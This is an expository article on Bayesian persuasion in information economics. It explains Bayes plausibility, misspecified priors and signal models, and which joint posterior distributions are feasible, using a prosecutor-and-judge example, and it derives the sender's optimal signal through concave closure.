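# Bayesian Persuasion with Correct and Misspecified Priors: Which Distributions of Posterior Beliefs Are Possible

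## Background: priors, signals and posterior beliefs

Bayesian persuasion is a model from game theory and information economics in which a sender influences a receiver's decision by choosing what information the receiver will get. The sender does not pay or threaten the receiver and cannot falsify the evidence, so the sender can influence the decision only by changing the receiver's beliefs. The basic question is which beliefs the sender can bring about, and how often. When both parties start from the same correct beliefs, any distribution of final beliefs is possible as long as it averages out to the initial belief. There is a growing literature on how far this result holds when the receiver starts from wrong beliefs or misreads the evidence.

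Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the mathematics in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal the contents of the American arsenal (Kamenica, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, 2019). They modelled the problem as a repeated game in which one player knows which game is being played and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. Their method stayed within the theory of repeated games until Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, modelled the choice of information itself.

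### States, signals and Bayes' rule

The state, written ω, is the fact that the receiver cares about but does not know. It takes one of a finite number of values. The true prior, p(ω), is the actual probability of each state before any evidence arrives. The receiver's prior, q(ω), is the probability the receiver assigns to each state at that point. In the standard model, the two priors are equal and everyone knows that they are.

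A signal, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each message s in each state, π(s|ω). Some authors call it an experiment, which is a good way to picture it: a medical trial, a forensic test or an audit produces one result or another, with odds that depend on the truth. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, and moves from the prior to a posterior belief μ by Bayes' rule:

μ(ω|s) = π(s|ω) q(ω) / Σ π(s|ω′) q(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

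The numerator is the probability that the receiver assigned in advance to state ω and message s occurring together. The denominator is the total probability she assigned to message s across all states. Replacing q with p in the formula gives the correct posterior, ν, which is the belief that the message justifies. If the receiver's prior is correct and she understands the signal correctly, μ and ν are equal.

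### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge (the receiver) gets a payoff of 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the sender prefers. The prosecutor (the sender) gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. He must by law report its full outcome.

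Suppose he orders a single forensic test that comes back positive for 70 percent of guilty defendants and 10 percent of innocent ones. (These rates are illustrative and do not come from Kamenica and Gentzkow.) Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty, and 210 of those test positive. The other 700 are innocent, and 70 of those test positive. After a positive result, the judge therefore believes the defendant is guilty with probability 210/280 = 0.75. Of the 720 defendants who test negative, 90 are guilty, so the judge's belief after a negative result is 90/720 = 0.125. The judge convicts after a positive result and acquits after a negative one, so 28 percent of defendants are convicted.

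If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. If he always uncovers the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. The forensic test produces slightly fewer convictions than that, even though some innocent people are convicted. When the judge convicts after the test, her belief is 0.75, but 0.5 would have been enough. The prosecutor can therefore get more convictions with a different investigation than with any of these three.

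### What the sender commits to

The prosecutor first picks a signal, and the judge sees which one he picked. Chance then determines the state and, through the signal, the message. The judge sees the message and acts. The prosecutor therefore chooses the signal before he knows what message it will produce, and he cannot change it afterwards. The working-paper version, Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), divides this into two commitments, that the sender limits what he will learn and that he discloses everything he does learn.

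Without commitment, the prosecutor would win no convictions. Economists call it cheap talk when he can say whatever he likes without penalty. If some statement made conviction more likely, he would make it whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. The statement would then carry no information, so the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit.

A prosecutor who can hide results but not forge them has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose he runs the forensic test twice, independently, and shows the judge a positive result if he gets one. At least one of the two tests comes back positive for 91 percent of the guilty and 19 percent of the innocent, so if the judge knows what he is doing, a positive result raises her belief that the defendant is guilty only to 0.67. With six tests, it raises her belief only to 0.48, and she acquits. The report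 she sees is identical in both cases, but what she should infer from it depends on what she would have seen if the results had been different, which commitment fixes.

The most common objection to the model is that real senders may not be able to commit to a signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where something outside the model enforces commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and a prosecutor will willingly disclose unfavourable evidence. Drug companies have to register the design of a clinical trial before enrolling patients. A school that publishes its grading policy is in much the same position. Kamenica notes that it doesn't matter if the school already knows each student's ability, because the labour market knows the policy and the policy applies to everyone.

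Another worry is that the model lets the prosecutor choose any signal, even though no prosecutor can discover the whole truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow respond by redefining the state as the result of the most informative investigation he could run. Choosing a signal then means choosing how much of that result to obscure. They also show that the sender gains at least as much under full commitment as in any other communication game between the same two parties, so the model still gives an upper bound on that gain when commitment fails.

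Recent work suggests that a sender can achieve the full-commitment payoff without full commitment more often than one might expect. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) split the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows which signal the sender chose, the sender discloses everything, and the sender cannot fabricate results. They drop the first two and keep the third. In their model, the sender runs experiments privately, without the receiver knowing how many, and chooses which results to show. She can still do as well as under full commitment if she can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing" response, an action that is no better for the sender, in any state, than what she would get under the full-commitment solution. The second condition always holds when the sender wants the same thing regardless of the truth,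 as the prosecutor does.

A sender who can hide failed experiments can compensate by running a more demanding test. Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a product is good and will adopt it only if that belief reaches 0.75. After each experiment, the seller has an even chance of being unable to run another. She uses a test whose positive result would on its own justify a belief of 0.83, and the buyer lowers this to exactly 0.75 to allow for failures she may have hidden. This works only if the sender cannot forge results. With cheap talk, the sender generally falls short of the full-commitment payoff, though a long-lived sender with a reputation to protect can sometimes come close.

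### Describing a signal by the beliefs it produces

There are a great many possible signals, but most differences between them are irrelevant because all that matters about a message is the posterior it leads to. If the laboratory in the forensic example tossed a coin to decide whether to print each positive result in red or blue ink, the signal would have three messages instead of two. But red and blue would both move the judge's belief to 0.75, and she would do the same thing after either.

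We can therefore describe a signal by its distribution of posteriors, τ, which gives the true probability of each belief the receiver can end up with. For the forensic test, with or without coloured ink, τ puts probability 0.28 on a belief of 0.75 and probability 0.72 on a belief of 0.125. The average posterior is 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.125 = 0.3, which equals the prior. This equality always holds when the prior is shared and correct, and Kamenica and Gentzkow call it Bayes plausibility.

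The distribution of posteriors τ also determines the sender's expected payoff, even if the sender cares about the state as well as the action. This is because a correct Bayesian's beliefs are well calibrated. Among all the defendants whom the judge believes guilty with probability 0.75, three quarters are guilty. Each posterior therefore determines both what the judge will do and how often each state occurs when the judge holds that belief. Given the prior and τ, one can also reconstruct a signal that produces τ, so the sender can search over distributions of beliefs instead of every conceivable investigation.

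When a receiver has the wrong prior, the receiver's posterior beliefs are no longer calibrated. For example, a judge may assign a 0.75 probability of guilt to each defendant in a group of whom only half are guilty. A sender who cares about the state must then track both μ and ν.

### Three ways for the receiver to be wrong

The receiver in the standard model has the correct prior, understands the signal and applies Bayes' rule. Each of these assumptions can fail separately, with different consequences.

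A receiver can have a wrong prior over states and still understand the signal perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies this case. The sender and receiver openly disagree about how likely each state is, but the experiment is "commonly understood", meaning that they agree on the probability of each message in each state. Both also give every state positive probability. This matters because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise the probability of a state the receiver has ruled out. Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is true. They compute frequencies using the sender's prior, so these are the true frequencies if that prior is correct.

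The agent can instead have a wrong signal model, meaning she assigns the wrong probabilities to messages given the state. A judge who thinks the laboratory is sloppier than it is will update too little on a positive result, even if her prior is correct. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) gives the general form, in which the agent updates by Bayes' rule from a subjective joint distribution over states and messages, while the messages come from a different, true distribution. Molavi's only restriction is that the agent cannot treat messages that occur as impossible or vanishingly rare.

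Finally, the receiver can have the right prior and signal model and still not use Bayes' rule. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) summarises a framework by de Clippel and Zhang for persuading such a receiver, in which the sender knows her updating rule and takes it into account. The rules it covers include base-rate overweighting, where she gives the prior more weight than Bayes' rule does, and linear underreaction, where her new belief is a weighted mixture of the prior and the Bayesian posterior, so she updates in the right direction but not far enough.

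The forensic test shows how the errors differ. Only the judge differs between the rows below. In every row, 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the test is positive 28 percent of the time.

| The judge | Belief after a positive result | Belief after a negative result | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes no mistake | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| has a wrong prior: 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
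| has a wrong signal model: thinks 30 percent of the innocent test positive, not 10 | 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.25 |
| underreacts: moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires | 0.525 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The judge with the wrong prior has an average posterior between her own prior and the correct one. The judge with the wrong signal model starts with the correct prior, but her average posterior moves away from it. The judge who underreacts has an average posterior of 0.30, the same as the judge who makes no mistake, so the average alone cannot reveal her error.

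Authors use "misspecified prior" for two of these errors. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) uses it for a wrong prior over states. In its example, a company knows that a project has a 35 percent chance of being sustainable and a 30 percent chance of being profitable. The company wrongly treats the two as independent, so it puts the chance of both at 10.5 percent when it is really 15, but it interprets the signal correctly. Molavi writes of a misspecified prior "about the distribution of signals", which is a wrong signal model. The two errors are related because a wrong prior over states also produces wrong forecasts of the messages. For example, a judge who starts from 0.5 expects 40 percent of tests to come back positive. Both are errors in the joint distribution over states and messages, but they call for different tests, so it is clearer to keep "misspecified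 prior" for a wrong q and to call a wrong π a wrong signal model.

An observer who sees only a person's beliefs cannot always tell a wrong signal model from a failure to use Bayes' rule. The underreacting judge has beliefs of 0.525 and 0.2125 (the table rounds the latter). A judge who applies Bayes' rule correctly from a prior of 0.3, but believes that the test comes back positive for 49 percent of the guilty and 19 percent of the innocent, would arrive at the same two beliefs. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) studies this link between biased updating rules and wrong signal models, and *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) concludes that many rules that look non-Bayesian are observationally equivalent to Bayes' rule applied to a wrong model.

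## Testing a distribution of posteriors against a shared, correct prior

Suppose an adviser tells the prosecutor that, with the right investigation, the judge will end up with a belief of 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half. Before anyone designs that investigation, it is worth knowing whether it can exist. If the judge has the correct prior and understands the signal, one calculation settles the matter. Some signal produces a distribution of posteriors τ if and only if the posteriors in τ average to the prior. With finitely many posteriors, the condition is

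Σ τ(s) μ_s(ω) = p(ω) for every state ω,

where the sum runs over the posteriors, μ_s(ω) is the probability that posterior s gives to state ω, and τ(s) is how often that posterior occurs.

The forensic test in the last section met this condition, which is called Bayes plausibility. Economists mostly know the result from Kamenica and Gentzkow, but Terstiege and Wasser (2023), in *Experiments versus distributions of posteriors*, trace it to Blackwell's 1951 work on comparing statistical experiments. In Aumann and Maschler's theory of repeated games, it is called the "splitting lemma" because a signal splits the prior into several posteriors.

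### Why every signal meets the condition

Take any signal π and one of its messages, s. The message arrives with total probability τ(s) = Σ π(s|ω′) p(ω′), and Bayes' rule gives the posterior μ_s(ω) = π(s|ω) p(ω) / τ(s). Multiplying both sides by τ(s) gives

τ(s) μ_s(ω) = π(s|ω) p(ω).

Each side is the probability that the state is ω and the message is s. Summing over all messages turns the left-hand side into the average posterior and the right-hand side into p(ω), because the probabilities π(s|ω) sum to one. In the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect more information to change your mind, you haven't changed it already.

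The average has to include every case. Guilty defendants test positive 70 percent of the time, so the judge's average belief that they are guilty is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.5625. Her average belief that innocent defendants are guilty is 0.1875. Neither average should equal the prior of 0.3, because informative evidence moves beliefs towards the truth on average. Only the average over both groups, 0.3 × 0.5625 + 0.7 × 0.1875, equals 0.3. An observer who looked only at guilty defendants, or only at positive tests, would wrongly find a violation.

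### Building the signal from the posteriors

For the converse, start with a list of posteriors and frequencies that averages to the prior, and give each posterior its own message. In state ω, send message s with probability

π(s|ω) = μ_s(ω) τ(s) / p(ω).

The numbers μ_s(ω) τ(s) / p(ω) are never negative, but in each state ω they must also sum to one over messages. The numerators sum to the average posterior probability of ω, so the total is one if that average equals p(ω). This is the only step that uses Bayes plausibility.

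We now check that the signal produces the intended distribution of posteriors. Message s has total probability Σ_ω π(s|ω) p(ω) = τ(s) Σ_ω μ_s(ω) = τ(s), as intended, because the probabilities in each posterior sum to one. A receiver who sees s applies Bayes' rule and gets the intended posterior, π(s|ω) p(ω) / τ(s) = μ_s(ω).

The formula is Bayes' rule solved for the probability of a message given the state. To double the probability of a state, a message must arrive twice as often in that state as it does overall. Dividing by p(ω) requires every state to have positive prior probability. If a state has prior probability zero, the condition implies that every posterior in the list also gives it probability zero, so we can drop that state.

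### Two proposals at a prior of 0.3

The judge from the last section has a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The first proposed distribution has a posterior belief of 0 with frequency 0.4 and 0.5 with frequency 0.6. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior, so the proposal passes.

To recover the signal, call the two messages "innocent" and "guilty". For a guilty defendant, the formula gives the message "guilty" probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1. For an innocent one it gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, which leaves 4/7 for the message "innocent". Among 1,000 defendants the investigation sorts them like this:

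| | Message "guilty" | Message "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Innocent defendants | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| All defendants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 on average |

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chooses this investigation. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent, and she makes no error of reasoning.

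The adviser's proposal, 0.2 and 0.8 with equal frequency, fails because it averages 0.5 and the prior is 0.3. A correct Bayesian's beliefs are calibrated, so out of 1,000 defendants, 400 of the 500 she puts at 0.8 would be guilty, as would 100 of the 500 she puts at 0.2. That makes 500 guilty defendants, but there are only 300. Under the formula, the investigation would also have to send the "0.8" message to guilty defendants with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 4/3, which is impossible.

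The beliefs 0.2 and 0.8 can stay, and only their frequencies need to change. If w is the frequency of 0.8, then 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.3, so w = 1/6. The signal then sends the "0.8" message to 4/9 of the guilty and 1/21 of the innocent. With only two posteriors in a two-state problem, the prior fixes the frequencies in this way. The prior also has to lie between the two posteriors. If it were 0.1, no frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8 would average to it.

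When there are more than two states, the posterior probability of each state must average to its prior probability. Suppose a defendant is innocent, guilty of manslaughter or guilty of murder, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two equally frequent posteriors, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), average to the prior, so they pass the test. If the second posterior were (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the average probability of innocence would still be 0.5, but manslaughter would average 0.2 and murder 0.3, so the test would fail. One equation is always redundant because probabilities sum to one, so here it is enough to check any two of the three states.

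### What the condition leaves free

The condition fixes the mean of the posteriors and nothing else about them. It places no limit on how many there are, and they can be bunched or scattered, symmetric or lopsided. All of these distributions are possible at a prior of 0.3:

| Posterior beliefs in guilt | How often each occurs | What the evidence does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | always | nothing |
| 0 and 1 | 70% and 30% | reveals the truth |
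| 0 and 0.31 | 1 in 31 and 30 in 31 | nearly always adds a little suspicion, occasionally clears the defendant |
| about 0.293 and 0.99 | 99% and 1% | usually changes almost nothing, rarely all but proves guilt |
| any value from 0 to 0.6 | all equally likely | gives a finely graded score |

The third row is the most likely to mislead an observer. The judge's belief rises in 97 percent of cases, which looks like bias towards guilt. But the rises are tiny and the rare fall is large, so the average is exactly 0.3. How often beliefs rise is not a test of bias, because the size of the movements matters just as much.

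The mean limits how often an extreme belief can occur. If the judge is to hold a belief of 0.9 with frequency t, the signal must send the corresponding message to guilty defendants with probability 0.9t / 0.3. This probability cannot exceed one, so t is at most 1/3. In general, a posterior μ can occur with a frequency of at most the smallest value of p(ω)/μ(ω) across states. This limit is always above zero when the prior gives every state positive probability, so observing a single belief cannot rule out a shared, correct prior. The test requires the whole distribution, or at least the full list of beliefs that occur. For instance, if the judge's belief never falls below 0.4, the list alone is enough to rule out a shared prior of 0.3.

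If a distribution of posteriors fails the test, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the test does not identify which. A distribution can also pass when an assumption is false. The underreacting judge's posteriors passed in the last section, and those of a receiver with a wrong prior can pass too, as a later section explains.

### Infinitely many states or messages

The fifth row of the table has infinitely many posteriors, but the formula still works as long as the number of states is finite, with a density, here 1/0.6, replacing the frequency τ(s). Guilty defendants get the score x with density x/0.18 and innocent ones with density (1 − x)/0.42. Each of these integrates to one from 0 to 0.6.

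The case of infinitely many states is harder, because the formula divides by p(ω) and each state may have probability zero. Suppose the state is a defendant's share of the blame for an accident and the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. Using densities in the formula often works here too, but if the investigation reveals the exact share, each posterior puts all its weight on a single value and has no density. In their web appendix, Kamenica and Gentzkow state that the result still holds when the states form a compact metric space, such as a closed interval, but they offer the proof only on request. Terstiege and Wasser found no published proof for the general case and supplied one.

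They prove that when the state and signal spaces are both compact and metrisable, some experiment induces τ if and only if τ averages to the prior, as in the finite case. The proof first builds a joint distribution by drawing a posterior μ from τ and then a state from μ. Since τ averages to the prior, these states follow the prior. The signal is the distribution of the posterior conditional on the state. With finitely many states, the joint probability is τ(s) μ_s(ω), and dividing by p(ω) gives the finite formula. In the general case, a theorem from probability theory guarantees that the conditional distribution exists even where this division is undefined. In the accident example, the procedure draws a share of blame x, which gives a posterior certain of x, and then draws the state x. Conditional on the state, the message is the state itself, which is full disclosure.

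So the general version adds no new restriction, but it makes the test usable in models where a finite version would be awkward. Terstiege and Wasser cite their own earlier work on a buyer who chooses what to learn about a product. With an interval of states, the buyer's best experiment sends one message in each state, which sorts the states into groups, whereas with finitely many states it would have to randomise.

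Allowing infinitely many messages can also matter when there are only finitely many states. Terstiege and Wasser point to games in which senders compete, such as bidders who disclose information to an auctioneer, where an equilibrium may exist only if signals can have infinitely many messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow restrict signals to finitely many messages and regard this as harmless, which is correct for their single sender.

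### Two receivers who see different evidence

When several receivers all see the same message, they reach the same posterior. Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, note that a distribution of posteriors is then possible exactly when it is Bayes plausible and the receivers' beliefs are always identical. With private messages, each receiver's beliefs must still average to the prior, but that is no longer sufficient.

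Two jurors, Alice and Bob, share a correct prior of 0.5 that the defendant is guilty, but they see different evidence. Under a proposed distribution of posteriors, half the time Alice's belief is 0 and Bob's is 1, and the other half Alice's is 1 and Bob's is 0. Each juror's beliefs average 0.5, so each passes the test separately. But a Bayesian with a correct prior who is certain of something is right with probability one, and here Alice and Bob are always certain of opposite things, so one of them must be wrong. No pair of signals can produce this distribution from a shared, correct prior.

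Herings and colleagues show that a signal can produce a given combination of posteriors with positive probability if and only if there is at least one state that every receiver still thinks possible. No signal can therefore make one receiver certain of guilt and another certain of innocence. Bob can be certain of guilt while Alice puts its probability at 0.01, but only rarely. Alice's belief can be 0.01 in at most 0.5/0.99 of cases, or about half, and the defendant is guilty in only 1 percent of those. Since Bob can be certain of guilt only when the defendant is guilty, this combination can occur in at most about 0.5 percent of all cases.

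Milder disagreements can occur more often, but their frequency is still limited. Suppose that Alice assigns probability 0.8 to guilt and Bob 0.2 in 500 of 1,000 cases, and that these are reversed in the other 500. Of the first 500 defendants, 400 must be guilty if Alice's beliefs are calibrated and 100 if Bob's are, so this is also impossible.

The general condition for two receivers applies this count to every set A of possible beliefs for Alice and every set B for Bob. It comes from Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), and *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2021) explains and extends it. The sum of Alice's beliefs over the group of cases where her belief is in A equals the number of guilty defendants in that group. The same holds for Bob and B. Cases in both groups contribute the same guilty defendants to both totals, so Alice's total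 can exceed Bob's by at most the number of cases in her group but not in his, and vice versa.

The joint distribution is feasible for some shared prior if and only if these two limits hold for every choice of A and B. When A and B each contain all possible beliefs, the limits make the two totals equal, so the condition already requires both jurors' beliefs to have the same average.

Even a very small violation makes a distribution infeasible. In one of Arieli and colleagues' examples, Alice's belief is 9/40 in 45 percent of cases, 3/4 in 50 percent and 19/40 in the remaining 5 percent. Bob's belief is 1/2 whenever Alice's is 9/40 or 3/4, and when Alice's is 19/40 it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both average 1/2. Out of 8,000 cases, Bob's belief is 1/2 in 7,600, which implies that 3,800 of those defendants are guilty. Alice's beliefs in the same 7,600 cases imply 810 + 3,000 = 3,810. The distribution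 is infeasible because the two counts would have to be equal.

Arieli and colleagues also interpret the condition in terms of trade. Imagine tickets that pay 1 if the defendant is guilty, and a mediator who sees both jurors' beliefs. In the example, the mediator buys a ticket from Bob for 1/2 whenever that is Bob's belief, and sells a ticket to Alice whenever her belief is 9/40 or 3/4, at a price equal to that belief. Neither juror loses on average, because their beliefs are calibrated and each trades at a price they consider fair. But the mediator would gain 10 over the 8,000 cases, which is impossible unless a juror loses, so the distribution is not feasible. For two receivers, a joint distribution is feasible exactly when no trading rule of this kind, buying on one set of beliefs and selling on another, guarantees the mediator a profit. The rule sometimes has to be more complicated than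 a simple cut-off. Here the mediator does not sell to Alice when her belief is 19/40, which lies between the two beliefs at which she can buy, and no cut-off rule would show that the distribution is infeasible.

The condition allows two people who share a prior and learn about the same fact to have independent or even negatively correlated beliefs. Suppose that if the defendant is innocent, the jurors' beliefs in guilt (Alice's first) are (1/4, 1/2) with probability 3/4 and (3/4, 0) with probability 1/4. If the defendant is guilty, they are (3/4, 1/2) with probability 3/4 and (1/4, 1) with probability 1/4. Both jurors' beliefs are calibrated, and Bob's belief averages 5/8 when Alice's is 1/4 and 3/8 when hers is 3/4. The covariance between their beliefs is −1/32, which Arieli and colleagues show is the lowest possible at a prior of 0.5.

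These limits on disagreement are related to Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. It says that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the posteriors must be equal. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2021), the longer study that the examples above come from, gives a quantitative version of the theorem and shows that it is equivalent to the 1995 condition. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) bounds the gap between two people's posteriors when it is only approximately common knowledge that each posterior lies in a certain interval. The bound depends on the widths of the intervals and the quality of the approximation.

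### Three or more receivers

With three receivers, checking them two at a time is not enough. Herings and colleagues give an example with a prior of 1/6 on one of two states, which we can take to be guilt. Three jurors assign probabilities of guilt (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) with frequency 1/6 each, and (0, 0, 0) with frequency 1/2. Each juror's beliefs average 1/6. Any two of the jurors are also consistent with each other, because their beliefs are calibrated if the defendant is guilty exactly when both of them are at 1/2. But in each of the four combinations, at least one juror is certain that the defendant is innocent. If the jurors are correct Bayesians, no defendant is ever guilty, which contradicts the prior.

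For any number of receivers and any finite set of states, Herings and colleagues express feasibility as a system of linear equations. The unknowns are how much of each belief combination's frequency to assign to each state, and none can be negative. The distribution is feasible if and only if some assignment makes every receiver's beliefs calibrated. In the three-juror example, no part of any combination's frequency can be assigned to guilt, so the system has no solution. When a solution exists, it also gives the signal. For each combination, dividing the amount assigned to a state by that state's prior probability gives the chance of sending the corresponding messages in that state.

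A computer can solve such a system when the list of combinations is short, but Arieli and colleagues warn that the system can quickly become very complicated. A distribution with infinitely many combinations needs other methods. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (2022) avoids some of the difficulty by tracking only the share of people who hold each belief, not who they are. Its characterisation does not become more complex as the population grows.

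The problem becomes much simpler if the observer also knows the true state in each case. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) takes as given a separate joint distribution of beliefs for each state. These distributions are feasible if and only if each receiver's own beliefs, taken alone, are feasible across the states, so it is enough to apply the single-receiver test to each receiver. If the prior probability of guilt is p, a receiver must hold belief x in guilt x/p times as often for guilty defendants as for defendants overall, and (1 − x)/(1 − p) times as often for innocent ones. Within a state, the receivers' beliefs can be correlated in any way.

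In the proof, each receiver's message is the belief they are supposed to hold, and the messages are drawn jointly from the proposed distribution of beliefs given the true state. Each receiver sees only their own message, so its correlation with the others' messages does not affect what they infer.

This also explains why disagreement is limited when the states are pooled. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a private test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time in either state, so that at a prior of 0.5 their posterior beliefs are always 0.9 or 0.1. They disagree only when exactly one test is wrong. This happens at most 20 percent of the time, when their errors never coincide, and 18 percent of the time if their errors are independent. With perfect tests, neither is ever wrong, so they never disagree.

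## Finding the sender's best distribution under a shared prior

An investigation affects the prosecutor's payoff only through the judge's posteriors, so he can first find the best Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors and then design an investigation that produces it.

### What each posterior is worth to the sender

Suppose the receiver ends up with posterior μ. She takes the action a*(μ) that is best for her at that belief or, if several are equally good, the one the sender likes most. If v(a, ω) is the sender's payoff from action a in state ω, his expected payoff at that posterior is

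v̂(μ) = Σ μ(ω) v(a*(μ), ω), where the sum runs over all states.

This is the sender's value function. The posterior determines the receiver's action and also weights the states in the sender's expected payoff. The prosecutor cares only about the verdict, so his value function is a step function that equals 0 at beliefs below 0.5 and 1 at beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

The sender now chooses posteriors μ_s and frequencies τ(s) to

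maximise Σ τ(s) v̂(μ_s), subject to Σ τ(s) μ_s = p.

Kamenica points out that searching over signals directly is harder, partly because changing a signal alters both how often each message arrives and how the receiver responds to it. When the sender chooses a distribution of posteriors instead, the function v̂ is fixed, and he chooses only which points on it to use and how often.

### Reading the best payoff off a graph

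With two states, we can plot v̂ with the belief on the horizontal axis and the sender's payoff on the vertical axis. A signal with two posteriors gives two points on this graph. The signal's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the line segment joining them, because the frequencies that weight the two beliefs to average to the prior also weight the two payoffs. For the forensic test from the first section, the segment joins (0.125, 0) to (0.75, 1). At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.175/0.625 = 0.28, the conviction rate we counted earlier.

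The sender's best payoff is the highest point above the prior that any such averaging reaches. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this payoff is V(p), where p is the prior and V is the concave closure of v̂, the lowest concave function lying on or above v̂. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph.) A string pulled tight over the top of the graph of v̂ would trace V.

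No signal can give the sender more than V(p). Since V is never below v̂, the average of v̂ over the posteriors is at most the average of V, and since V is concave, that is at most V at the average posterior, which is p. The sender can reach V(p) because the point (p, V(p)) is an average of points on the graph of v̂ whose beliefs average to p, and some signal produces those beliefs. Without the rule that ties go to the sender, he might only be able to get arbitrarily close to V(p).

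### Solving the prosecutor's problem

The concave closure V of the prosecutor's step function rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and is flat after that. So V(μ) = 2μ for beliefs up to 0.5, and V(μ) = 1 for higher beliefs. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6.

The sloping line touches the graph at 0 and 0.5, so the sender's best distribution uses these two posteriors. For them to average to the prior of 0.3, the belief 0.5 must occur 60 percent of the time. The investigation from the last section achieves this by reporting "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones.

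| Investigation | Judge's posteriors | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |
| Forensic test | 0.125 and 0.75 | 28% | 84% |
| Full disclosure | 0 and 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best | 0 and 0.5 | 60% | 70% |

The line 2μ is on or above the step function at every belief μ, so the chance of conviction is at most twice the judge's belief. Her belief averages 0.3 under any investigation, so the conviction rate cannot exceed 60 percent.

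The forensic test falls short because 90 of the 300 guilty defendants test negative, and because a positive result raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.75 when she would convict at 0.5. The best investigation puts every guilty defendant in the "guilty" group, then adds innocent defendants until the judge is only just willing to convict.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold more widely. If an optimal signal leads the receiver to take the action that is worst for the sender in every state, the receiver is certain that this action is right. Now suppose that persuasion helps the sender and the receiver has finitely many actions. If an optimal signal produces a posterior that gives every state positive probability, the receiver is indifferent between two actions at that posterior. The exceptions are some coincidental cases in which the sender is indifferent too.

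Because the judge is indifferent when she convicts, she gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 percent of cases, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

### When persuasion helps

The sender gains from persuasion if and only if V(p) > v̂(p), meaning the closure lies strictly above the value function at the prior. For the prosecutor, this is true at every prior strictly between 0 and 0.5. At priors of 0.5 or more, the judge convicts without any evidence, so the prosecutor cannot do better.

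Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a condition that one can check without drawing the closure. The sender gains if two things are true:

- There is some belief at which he would rather have the receiver act on that belief than on the prior.
- At the prior, the receiver strictly prefers her chosen action to every other, by some fixed margin.

The second condition means that slightly bad news does not hurt the sender. At a prior of 0.3, a weak investigation could lower the judge's belief to 0.29 about 95 percent of the time and raise it to 0.5 the other 5 percent. She acquits at 0.29 just as she did at 0.3, so the sender gains the 5 percent of convictions and loses nothing. When the receiver has finitely many actions, she has this strict preference at almost every prior. The first condition is also necessary, because if no belief satisfies it, the sender does best to reveal nothing.

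If v̂ is concave, it equals its concave closure, so revealing nothing is optimal, and if v̂ is convex, full disclosure is optimal. *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (Dughmi, 2017) notes that v̂ is convex when the sender and receiver always have equal payoffs and concave when their payoffs always sum to zero.

### Value functions that are linear in beliefs

A linear value function is both concave and convex, so the sender is indifferent between no disclosure, partial disclosure and full disclosure. The average of a linear function over the posteriors equals its value at the average posterior, which is always the prior.

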